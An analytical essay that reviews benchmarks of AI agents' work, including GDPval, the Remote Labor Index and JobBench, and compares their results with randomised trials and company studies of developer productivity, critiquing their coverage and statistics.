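| Middle | software developers | performing complex and technical activities |
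| Most specific | designing and writing software | working with computers |

The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, but GPT-5 mapped only 10,288 of them, or 14%. Three benchmarks supply over two-thirds of the tasks, and many of those are nearly identical. The researchers therefore sampled the large benchmarks in small batches until new batches added few new categories. This was sensible, since 12,251 online shopping tasks from one benchmark would otherwise have dominated the results, but it left some benchmarks with very small samples. For example, the Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, most of them private, and only nine were included.

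### Crowded and neglected kinds of work

The most crowded job family is Computer and Mathematical, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Benchmarks neglect several other families even though much of their work happens on computers:

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and Engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

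The 88% for management probably overstates what an agent could do. A language model labelled every job task as either digital or physical, so a difficult conversation with an employee had to count as one or the other.

Wang and colleagues also weighted each occupation by its number of workers multiplied by their median salary. Management is especially neglected by this measure. Pay alone doesn't explain which work the benchmarks cover, because low-paid personal care also gets little attention. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers choose work that is easy to describe and check automatically. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the many benchmarks that check code or database records. The emphasis on programming is less narrow than it looks, because an agent can write software to do other kinds of work.

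The study's figures for work activities are easier to misread. Benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which the paper describes as less than 5% of US employment, although its own figures for the two, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. Nearly every office job involves both activities. Their shares look small because the study divides employment among 41 activities according to their importance in each job, so an average activity gets only about 2.4%. The near absence of "interacting with others", one of the four broad groups of activities, is much better evidence of an imbalance.

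### What 47.8% and 56.5% measure

The study reports that GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covers 47.8% of job families, and that all 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5%. These are not shares of work activities. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Job families covered | Work activities covered |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 24 of 41 (58.5%) |
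| All 43 benchmarks | 13 of 23 (56.5%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) |

A few of the study's other figures don't fit this pattern. It reports 44.4% of activities for TravelPlanner and 33.3% for DeepPlanning, but no whole number out of 41 gives either percentage. They match four out of nine and three out of nine of the narrower groups, so they probably can't be compared with the rest.

Coverage in this study is

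(categories with at least one task) / (all categories).

A job family counts as covered whether it has one matching task or thousands. Legal work received about 58 of the 19,179 matches between tasks and job families, but it adds as much to coverage as programming does. Either checking the dates in a contract or planning a murder defence would be enough to mark all legal work as covered. GDPval covers 11 families with tasks from 44 occupations, while O*NET lists 1,016.

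Activities are even easier to cover. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) mapped 615 business-school questions to O*NET and found that they involved 24 work activities, the same number as GDPval. All the answers are written analyses. One question asks whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who doesn't fit its collaborative culture. A good answer shows some judgement about staffing, but the model never has to tell the doctor the decision or deal with the colleagues afterwards.

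An occupation is also more than a list of tasks. An accountant prepares journal entries and reconciles accounts, but also notices when this month's invoice contradicts last month's and decides whom to tell. An agent could pass a separate test of each task and still miss the contradiction if no test included both invoices. Only 8.5% of the mapped tasks involved more than three job families, and 27% required a single activity.

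### Errors in the mapping and limits of the database

GPT-5 failed to map 8.8% of tasks to a usable domain and 4.5% to a usable activity. The paper describes the human check of the other mappings in two incompatible ways. In the main text, two annotators checked 90 tasks, with about 90% agreement. In the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, with 92% agreement for domains and 93% for activities. Both versions suggest that roughly one mapping in ten is wrong or incomplete. The true rate could be higher, because the students graded GPT-5's choices instead of making their own, which tends to increase agreement.

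Errors on this scale couldn't account for the large surplus of programming tasks, but they matter more in rare categories. If GPT-5 had wrongly placed 1% of all matches under Legal, there would be about 190 false matches there, more than three times the number reported for that category. The true share of legal work could therefore be lower than 0.3%. A single error can also add a whole family to the coverage figure. Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a task like the music recommendation system belonged under computing or media. If it went under media, it would count as coverage of media work even though it involves none.

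The comparison also applies only to the United States. The same benchmarks might match work even less well in a country with more farmers and street traders. O*NET describes occupations, so unpaid work such as caring for a relative has no weight. Pay is also an imperfect measure of value, since what an employer spends on a worker may be far from what the work is worth to a patient or a pupil.

### GDPval and the comparison with experts

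*GDPval* (2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations chosen for their economic importance rather than for how easily their work can be scored. They are the knowledge occupations with the highest total earnings in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and people in them earn a combined $3 trillion a year. A sales representative, for example, might have to revise a quotation using price lists and freight costs. Tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

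Experts in the occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's, and the score is usually the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. This makes 50% a poor definition of human level. If *t* is the share of ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score

*t* + (1 − *t*)/2.

With 20% ties, that is 60%.

GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% in March 2026. *LLM Benchmark Watch*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9%. The page gives the wrong release date for GPT-5.5, but the score is in line with GPT-5.4's. It also indicates that the experts preferred GPT-5.5's work more often than the human work, because even if 60% of comparisons were ties, a model only as good as the humans would score 80%. The score doesn't show that 85% of the model's work was ready to use, since an expert can prefer the better of two flawed reports.

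Results for newer models are harder to compare with these. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leaves GDPval out of its tables but reports that the model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives the same model a pass rate of 42.6% on 122 public tasks, so even these two figures must come from different versions of the benchmark or different scoring rules.

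Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks newer models on GDPval tasks, but it compares them with one another and not with human professionals. Its Elo ratings put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856, which means that Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 51% of comparisons between the two.

### The Remote Labor Index and whole projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark built from projects that freelancers had already completed. Its designers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client asked for. One project calls for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, with only a recorded voiceover as input.

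Three human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects accepted. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, but chance alone could produce a similar figure when agents rarely succeed. The best agent at first succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time.

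The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, from July 2026. For two of the models, it also reports how many projects an LLM judge would have accepted.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | no figure |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's errors would have hidden much of the benchmark's difficulty. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current models are often bad at operating the software. The judge's average score for older models was about right, so checking it only on those models wouldn't have revealed the problem.

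Fable 5's lead is large enough to take seriously. Its score corresponds to about 38 of 240 projects, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 21%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are five projects apart, which could easily be chance. Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that the score would have been 14.6% even if the model had failed the remaining 22.

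The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year reflects better scaffolds as well as better models. The original agents could spend $30 per project, while the new ones could spend $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and had a second agent criticise each draft before submission. Scale Labs lists no results for models released since July, so the best agents of late 2026 may do considerably better.

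### Why GPT-5.5 looks so different in the two benchmarks

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, although both count a model as successful if its work is at least as good as a person's. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two benchmarks involve different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and similar files, which language models produce well. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require 3D models, architectural drawings, video or audio, and the agent often has to use professional design software and judge the result by eye or ear.

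Task length is a less convincing explanation. Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take people 28.9 hours on average, about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success within the index did not fall on projects that took people longer. Agents took minutes to do some jobs that take a person hours, such as digital art, but failed at some that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

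The standard for success probably matters too. An expert who compares two reports may forgive a small omission if the rest is excellent, but a client can't use a video that stops halfway. According to Scale Labs, 35.7% of the failures on the Remote Labor Index involved incomplete work and 45.6% involved poor quality. Strictness alone can change a score considerably. On Patel and colleagues' business questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the grading criteria on average, but the same answers met all the criteria for only 49.6% of questions. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators could separate the effect of the standard from that of the work by applying their acceptance rule to GDPval's deliverables.

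Neither score estimates how much of the economy agents can automate. GDPval covers only knowledge work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes work that involves talking to the client, physical labour or results that take months to judge. In both benchmarks, someone else has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files. The Remote Labor Index also adds up the prices of the projects an agent completes. Unlike profits in a simulated market, these prices were paid to people for finished work, but they don't show whether a workplace gets more done with the agent.

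### Work that people want to hand over

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose the tasks in *JobBench* by workers' wishes as well as economic value. They started from a survey that asked more than 1,500 US workers which of their duties they would like AI to take over. They selected 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 on a five-point scale, giving priority to those with the highest total wages, and built 130 tasks from duties that workers wanted to delegate.

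Reporters, for example, most wanted help checking facts. In the corresponding JobBench task, an agent compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance, finds readings over the limit and identifies the communities at risk. GDPval's task for reporters is to edit an article using sources that someone has already assembled.

JobBench groups its grading criteria into chains and gives no credit for a chain unless the agent meets every criterion in it. If *w_r* is the weight of chain *r*, and *z_r* is 1 if the agent completes it and 0 otherwise, then

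task score = Σ *w_r z_r* / Σ *w_r*.

An agent that finds the right readings but applies the wrong legal limit would get no credit for a chain that includes both steps. This scoring is reasonable for fact-checking, because a faulty comparison leads to a correct conclusion only by luck.

The best of the 36 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9%, less than half its GDPval score. Li, Feng and colleagues attribute that gap to messier source files and harder reasoning, and scores on the easier half were 26 to 31 points higher. But some of the gap with GDPval must come from the all-or-nothing chains, not only from harder work.

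JobBench may still overstate how well agents do the work that people want to delegate. The designers kept a task only if their test agents had between them completed more than 90% of its chains. This filter removed faulty tasks, but it would also have removed sound tasks that no agent could do.

Li, Feng and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to encourage AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Choosing duties that workers dislike is a fair start, but it can't guarantee that outcome, because an employer could respond to automated fact-checking by hiring fewer reporters. Workers' wishes can also conflict with those of the people they serve. Readers might prefer a person to check whether their water is safe, especially if the agent scores below 50%.

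### What a public office would need to know

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether benchmarks suit public offices, which have obligations that freelancers don't. It derives six criteria from research on public administration and applies them to 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, using language models with checks by experts. A suitable benchmark would use realistic public-sector tasks, connect them into whole processes, and report cost and fairness as well as success. No benchmark met all six criteria. The largest gaps were in public-sector relevance and in what the benchmarks measured besides success.

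The finding that none met every criterion is a good reason for a public office not to rely on an existing score, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad at measuring what their designers had in mind. If each of six criteria were met by 30% of benchmarks, independently of the others, only about one of the 1,304 would meet all six. Most of the benchmarks were also never intended for government.

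Fairness needs its own measure because an overall success rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose an agent in a benefits office handles 1,000 applications and decides 90% of them correctly. It is right 95% of the time for the 800 applicants who write in fluent English, but only 70% of the time for the other 200. People in the second group are therefore six times as likely to get a wrong decision. Such a gap appeared in the retail tests with human customers, where one agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English.

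Cost can change the choice of agent as well. If one agent decides 90% of applications correctly for 50 cents each and another decides 91% correctly for $20 each, a leaderboard of success rates ranks the second agent higher. The office would have to decide whether ten fewer errors per thousand applications are worth an extra $19,500, or whether it could prevent more errors by paying staff to review the difficult cases.

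Requiring benchmarks to cover whole processes addresses the same weakness as the example of the accountant's two invoices. Rystrøm and colleagues point to the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal and to MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud. Researchers who study such failures often attribute them to too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. A benchmark in which an agent receives a complete file and only has to make a decision would repeat that mistake, because it leaves out whether the file was accurate and whether the applicant had a workable way to appeal.

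## The Stanford review of what agent evaluations leave out

Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford University, argue in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* that evaluations of agents concentrate on technical performance and neglect most of what makes an agent valuable at work. They conclude that benchmark results don't support the productivity gains that companies report.

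The Stanford reviewers are right that benchmarks alone can't establish such gains, but their evidence is weak. Some of their percentages contradict one another, and several of the failed systems they describe were not language-model agents. Workplace trials, which test the argument better, suggest that AI tools now increase the output of many software developers, but that the benefit depends on things most benchmarks leave out, such as the time people spend checking the work.

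### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Evaluations of agents mostly measure technical performance, such as task success, accuracy and speed.
- An agent's value at work also depends on the people who use it, on how it performs over time and on the setting.
- Good benchmark results therefore don't show that agents make companies more productive.

Suppose an agent drafts replies to insurance customers and gets 90% of them right. Its benchmark score is 90% whether or not staff can quickly spot the bad drafts, but it saves them a lot of time only if they can. Otherwise, they have to check every draft against the customer's file, which may take as long as writing the reply.

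The conclusion also depends on technical scores not predicting what the evaluations leave out. If agents with higher scores were reliably more useful at work, measuring technical performance might be enough. A review of what researchers measure can't settle whether they are, because that requires evidence from workplaces.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that one kind of evidence is insufficient. The productivity claims could still be true, and companies could support them with other evidence.

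### The review of 84 papers

The researchers searched for papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that proposed or applied an evaluation of agents. Two reviewers screened 138 papers, and 84 qualified. For each paper, the researchers recorded whether it used at least one measure of each kind:

| Kind of measure | Examples | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | task success, accuracy, response time | 83% |
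| Safety and governance | robustness, compliance, fairness | 53% |
| Human-centred | trust, ease of use, fit with people's work | 30% |
| Economic | cost savings, time savings, return on investment | 30% |
| Technical and human-centred together | | 15% |
| Any measure over time | | 5% |

The abstract calls the safety, human-centred and economic measures "peripheral", which is a strange description of the safety measures, since they appear in more than half of the papers.

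The breakdown by type of paper has a more serious problem:

| Kind of measure | Academic papers | Industry papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 96% | 87% | 83% |
| Human-centred | 34% | 57% | 30% |
| Economic | 14% | 39% | 30% |

If the academic and industry papers make up the whole sample, each overall figure should lie between the figures for the two groups, but only the economic one does. The 15% for papers with both technical and human-centred measures is also too low. If 96% of academic papers used technical measures and 34% used human-centred ones, at least 30% must have used both. For industry papers, the minimum is 44%.

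The percentages most likely have different denominators. A chart in the appendix is labelled N = 138 and, according to the accompanying text, gives shares of all examined papers as well as shares of the qualified ones. The overall figures may therefore describe all 138 papers, while the breakdown describes only the 84 qualified papers. The 53% for safety fits this explanation, because no whole number out of 84 rounds to 53% (44 papers would be 52% and 45 would be 54%). However, the main text presents the overall figures as shares of the qualified papers, and the appendix doesn't explain the mismatch. If the denominators do differ, between 34% and 57% of the qualified papers used human-centred measures, so the imbalance is smaller than the 30% suggests.

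The categories are also broad. A paper counts as human-centred even if a language model stands in for the user, so τ-bench would probably qualify although no person takes part. The share of papers that studied real users may be lower than the reported figure. The reviewers' 85% agreement was on which papers to include, and the review reports no agreement figure for how they categorised the measures.

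The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the general pattern is believable. Rystrøm and colleagues found similar gaps in their review for public offices. The scarcity of measures over time is the clearest result, since 5% is only about four of 84 papers or seven of 138.

Other researchers have repeated the figures without noting these problems. For example, Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, cites the 83% and 30% and adds that "only a minority of studies" consider safety, which contradicts the review's 53%.

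### Deployments that failed

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues argue that good technical results don't guarantee success at work, but several of the failures they describe in healthcare, finance and retail don't fit that argument.

One of the paper's examples is medical triage systems that did well in the laboratory but made "little to no difference" in clinics. Its source is a 2021 MIT Technology Review article about AI tools for detecting covid, published more than a year before ChatGPT, so it can't be evidence about the language-model agents the paper reviews. The paper cites the same article for its claim that "healthcare diagnostic agents" with 95% accuracy ended up in limited advisory roles. Another medical example, the self-diagnosis chatbot DoctorBot, also comes from a 2021 study.

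In retail, the best-known case is McDonald's automated drive-through, which once added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. Taking orders correctly was the system's whole task, so this was a technical failure rather than a case of people distrusting a sound system. An accuracy test with realistic customers could have revealed the problem. The paper gives no benchmark score for the system, so the case isn't evidence that a high score was misleading. The same points apply to New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told employers they could fire workers for reporting harassment. Both cases are better evidence that technical tests need wider coverage.

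The paper's estimates of lost value are hard to trace. It attributes the claim that projected returns fall by 70–80% to an article about health systems' plans for 2025, but its reference list dates that article to February 2016. The paper also covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents with high scores disappoint.

### Developers who were slower with AI

A randomised trial is a much stronger test. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none,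 and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers defined the effect as

(average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though the 95% interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

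Screen recordings and surveys help explain the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to contribute. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to small new projects or to code a developer doesn't know.

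At the time, leading models could solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help, but those scores did not predict how much time these developers would save. One likely reason is that many solutions that pass the benchmark's tests don't satisfy project maintainers. METR, which also ran the trial, found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. A developer who receives a nearly acceptable solution still has to find and fix what is wrong with it.

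The trial is weaker evidence that benchmark scores are useless, because it didn't compare models with different scores. It also measured developers working with AI, while SWE-bench Verified measures agents working alone.

The slowdown probably didn't last. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
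|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is clearly different from zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Holding back tasks can hide a benefit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on four of them and nothing on the rest. The average saving is 24%, but if the developer holds back those four tasks, the experiment finds no saving.

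The true benefit in late 2025 was therefore probably larger than the table suggests. This gives benchmarks some support, since coding benchmark scores also rose during 2025. But two experiments can't show how closely benchmark scores and time savings are related.

### More code and less human review

Company records cover many more developers, but nobody assigned the tools at random. The usual measure is the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes accepted into a project's code.

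In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that can edit code and run commands, in January 2026. They used the records of engineers who never adopted either tool to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without one. The adopters merged 24% more than this estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain lasted for the four months of the study.

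As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false starting date in October 2025 and found almost no effect (−1.1%). That result makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead, but something else could also have changed when they chose to adopt the tools. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They acknowledge that counting merged pull requests isn't the same as measuring the value they deliver.

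A study of another company, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), shows why that difference matters. It examined 28 months of records covering 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

AI probably explains only part of that rise. In the researchers' preferred analysis, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, AI use raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adopting AI at about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods may understate a benefit that grows with use, but the size of that benefit remains uncertain.

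The company's target didn't capture what happened to code review:

| | Before or soon after the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer | $42 | $856 |

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, so there is no sign that quality collapsed. But reversals are a crude measure and wouldn't show whether reviewers still understood the code. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. The company's chosen measure showed a success but didn't capture the extra cost or the thinner review.

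This supports the argument that value depends on more than technical output. It also means the claim of double-digit gains is less poorly supported than it was in 2025, at least for the amount of code developers produce.

### Whether better models bring better results

None of these studies directly tests whether a higher benchmark score leads to better results at work. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of newer and older models.

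He and colleagues checked whether developers who used AI pulled further ahead of those who didn't after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Software developers and benchmark results had suggested that the two Opus models were major advances. They found no clear extra gain after any of the three releases. This is weak evidence, because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, and the records don't show who used which model.

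*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each participant was given one of 13 language models or no AI, and experts graded the work on a seven-point scale. With AI, the average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91, and people worked faster. Each year of model progress reduced the time for a task by about 8%, or two minutes out of 25. Better models therefore helped more, as someone who trusts benchmarks would expect.

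But the quality of the participants' work didn't improve with more powerful models, even though the quality of the models' own output did. Merali suggests that people stop improving their work once it is good enough. The payment rules may have encouraged this, because a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a grade of 7. Someone who tested only the models would have predicted an improvement in quality that didn't happen when people used them.

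AI also raised earnings by only $0.34 a minute on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, compared with $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing. This isn't good evidence about agents, because participants used text chatbots with limited access to tools and had to carry out many of the steps themselves.

A trial in Kenyan clinics shows how a technical improvement can fail to produce a visible benefit. The clinics added a language-model tool to their medical records system to advise clinicians. The tool wasn't an agent, since it couldn't treat patients or prescribe. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All the surveyed clinicians who had the tool believed it had improved the care they gave.

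A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, counted treatment failures over 14 days among 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. According to ReachMD, a medical outlet, treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The trial shows that fewer recorded errors and satisfied clinicians don't establish that patients do better. Human-centred measures can therefore be misleading in the same way as technical ones. The tool may still have had some benefit, because failures were so rare that, assuming equal groups, the data would be compatible with a reduction in the failure rate of about 0.4 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the rate without the tool.

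A more direct test of benchmarks would randomly assign workers to agents with different scores, then check whether the agents rank the same by benchmark score as by the workers' results. Merali's experiment has most of this design, but its analysis uses each model's release date and computing power instead of its benchmark scores.

### The four-axis proposal

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose evaluating agents on four axes. The technical axis (*T*) covers success, accuracy and speed. The human-centred axis (*H*) covers trust, ease of use and collaboration. The temporal axis (*R*) covers stability and adaptation over time, and the contextual axis (*C*) covers rules, risks, costs and fit with an organisation's work. Each receives a score from 0 to 1, and the overall score is

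*U* = *w_T* *T* + *w_H* *H* + *w_R* *R* + *w_C* *C*,

where the weights add up to 1. For high-risk uses, the paper suggests weights of 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25.

The axes are a useful checklist, but the formula has a serious flaw. Suppose an agent gets full marks on three axes and zero on the human-centred one because staff refuse to use it. It still scores 0.75 overall, although an agent that nobody uses has no value. Setting a minimum for each axis would avoid this. The researchers recognise that the axes affect one another, but they don't test whether *U* predicts results at work or explain why the suggested weights are better than others.

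Reporting each measure in its own units, such as minutes, dollars or errors, would be more informative. An organisation could then decide how much each one matters.

### Cost and the time spent checking

*AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Princeton University, argued that evaluations should report an agent's cost alongside its accuracy. HAL, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, follows this approach. The costs it reports are the fees for running the models, which are useful for comparing agents but exclude the cost of the people who work with them.

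A simple formula includes those people. Let *c* be the cost of running the agent once, *r* the cost of checking its work, *p* its success rate and *h* the cost of having a person do the task. If a person redoes every failed task, the average cost of a finished task is

*c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

The agent saves money only if this is less than *h*, or equivalently if *c* + *r* < *p* × *h*. In the following invented example, a person costs $60 an hour and needs an hour for the task:

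| Success rate | Time to check | Agent | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no agent | none | $0 | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| 50% | 15 minutes | $2 | $15 | $30 | $47 |
| 50% | 40 minutes | $2 | $40 | $30 | $72 |
| 80% | 40 minutes | $2 | $40 | $12 | $54 |

An agent with a 50% success rate saves $13 per task if checking is quick but loses $12 if it is slow. The formula assumes that the person notices every failure. Any missed failure adds the cost of the damage it causes, which could be the largest cost in a clinic or a bank.

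Researchers can measure checking time from screen recordings, as Becker and colleagues did. They could also add it to a benchmark by giving reviewers a random sample of an agent's outputs and recording how long they take to accept or correct each one.

### Trust, time and setting

Validated questionnaires, whose questions have been tested, can measure trust more consistently than improvised surveys. One example is TrAAIT, which asks clinicians how useful an AI system is and how easily it fits into their work. In the Stanford review, only 18% of human-centred measures used a validated questionnaire.

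People should trust an agent when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, so high trust isn't necessarily good. A researcher can measure this by showing people a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and recording which ones they accept. Someone who accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 10% of the incorrect ones is using the agent well. A person who accepts 95% of both might rate the agent just as highly in a survey, but is not checking its work.

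Effects that develop over time have to be measured repeatedly. At the company that wanted to double its output, output took ten months to reach the target, so a study of the first few weeks would have missed most of the increase. Shukla proposes a program that monitors an agent's records for sudden or gradual changes in performance, safety, trust and cost. In simulations, it took 5.6 seconds to detect that an agent was drifting from its goal, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits. Such monitoring could alert a company to a change, but it can't show whether the agent was worth using.

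For *WorkWorlds* (2026), two experts built separate work environments for the same tasks. The same agent's pass rate differed between the two by an average of 6.6 percentage points, a third of the 19.8-point gap between the strongest and weakest agents. An agent's score in one environment could therefore misrepresent how it would perform in another, even for the same job.

### Objections

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues answer the possible objection that human-centred measures are too subjective by arguing that users' experience is worth measuring because it determines whether they adopt a system. That is a good reason to ask people whether they trust an agent, but not to ask how much time it saves them, because they can misjudge this. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

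In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much valuable work, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Surveys like this show what people believe, but a company shouldn't use them as its main evidence of productivity.

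Expert judgement is also imperfect, but researchers can measure its error. When METR asked maintainers to judge human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR used that figure as the baseline for the agents' work. Without it, METR would have blamed the agents for disagreements that also affect human developers.

Cost is a stronger objection. At $150 an hour, developers' pay for the 246 two-hour tasks in METR's first trial would come to about $74,000. The experts in *WorkWorlds* spent around 110 hours at $120 an hour, or about $13,200, excluding the cost of running agents. Trials are also slow, and the models tested may be out of date by the time the results appear.

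Cheaper methods exist but are less reliable. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an LLM judge to estimate, from 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings for seven staff members ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is much smaller. A sensible compromise would be to use cheap measures often and check them with an occasional trial.

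The best objection is that benchmarks shouldn't be expected to do much of this. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that benchmarks are necessary but can't predict results in use alone. No benchmark can test some of the assumptions that connect a test to its use, such as the assumption that fewer errors in a record lead to healthier patients. The Kenyan trial could test that assumption because it followed real patients.

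Benchmark designers can still report cost and consistency, vary the setting, and have people check a sample of the outputs. *AlphaEval* (2026) goes further by building 94 tasks from the needs of companies that already use agents and converting scores into dollar values. Those values would be a better guide to savings if the paper also subtracted the cost of checking and correcting the work. Measuring trust within a particular office and effects over many months is better left to the organisation that uses the agent, which should also provide the evidence for any productivity gain it claims.
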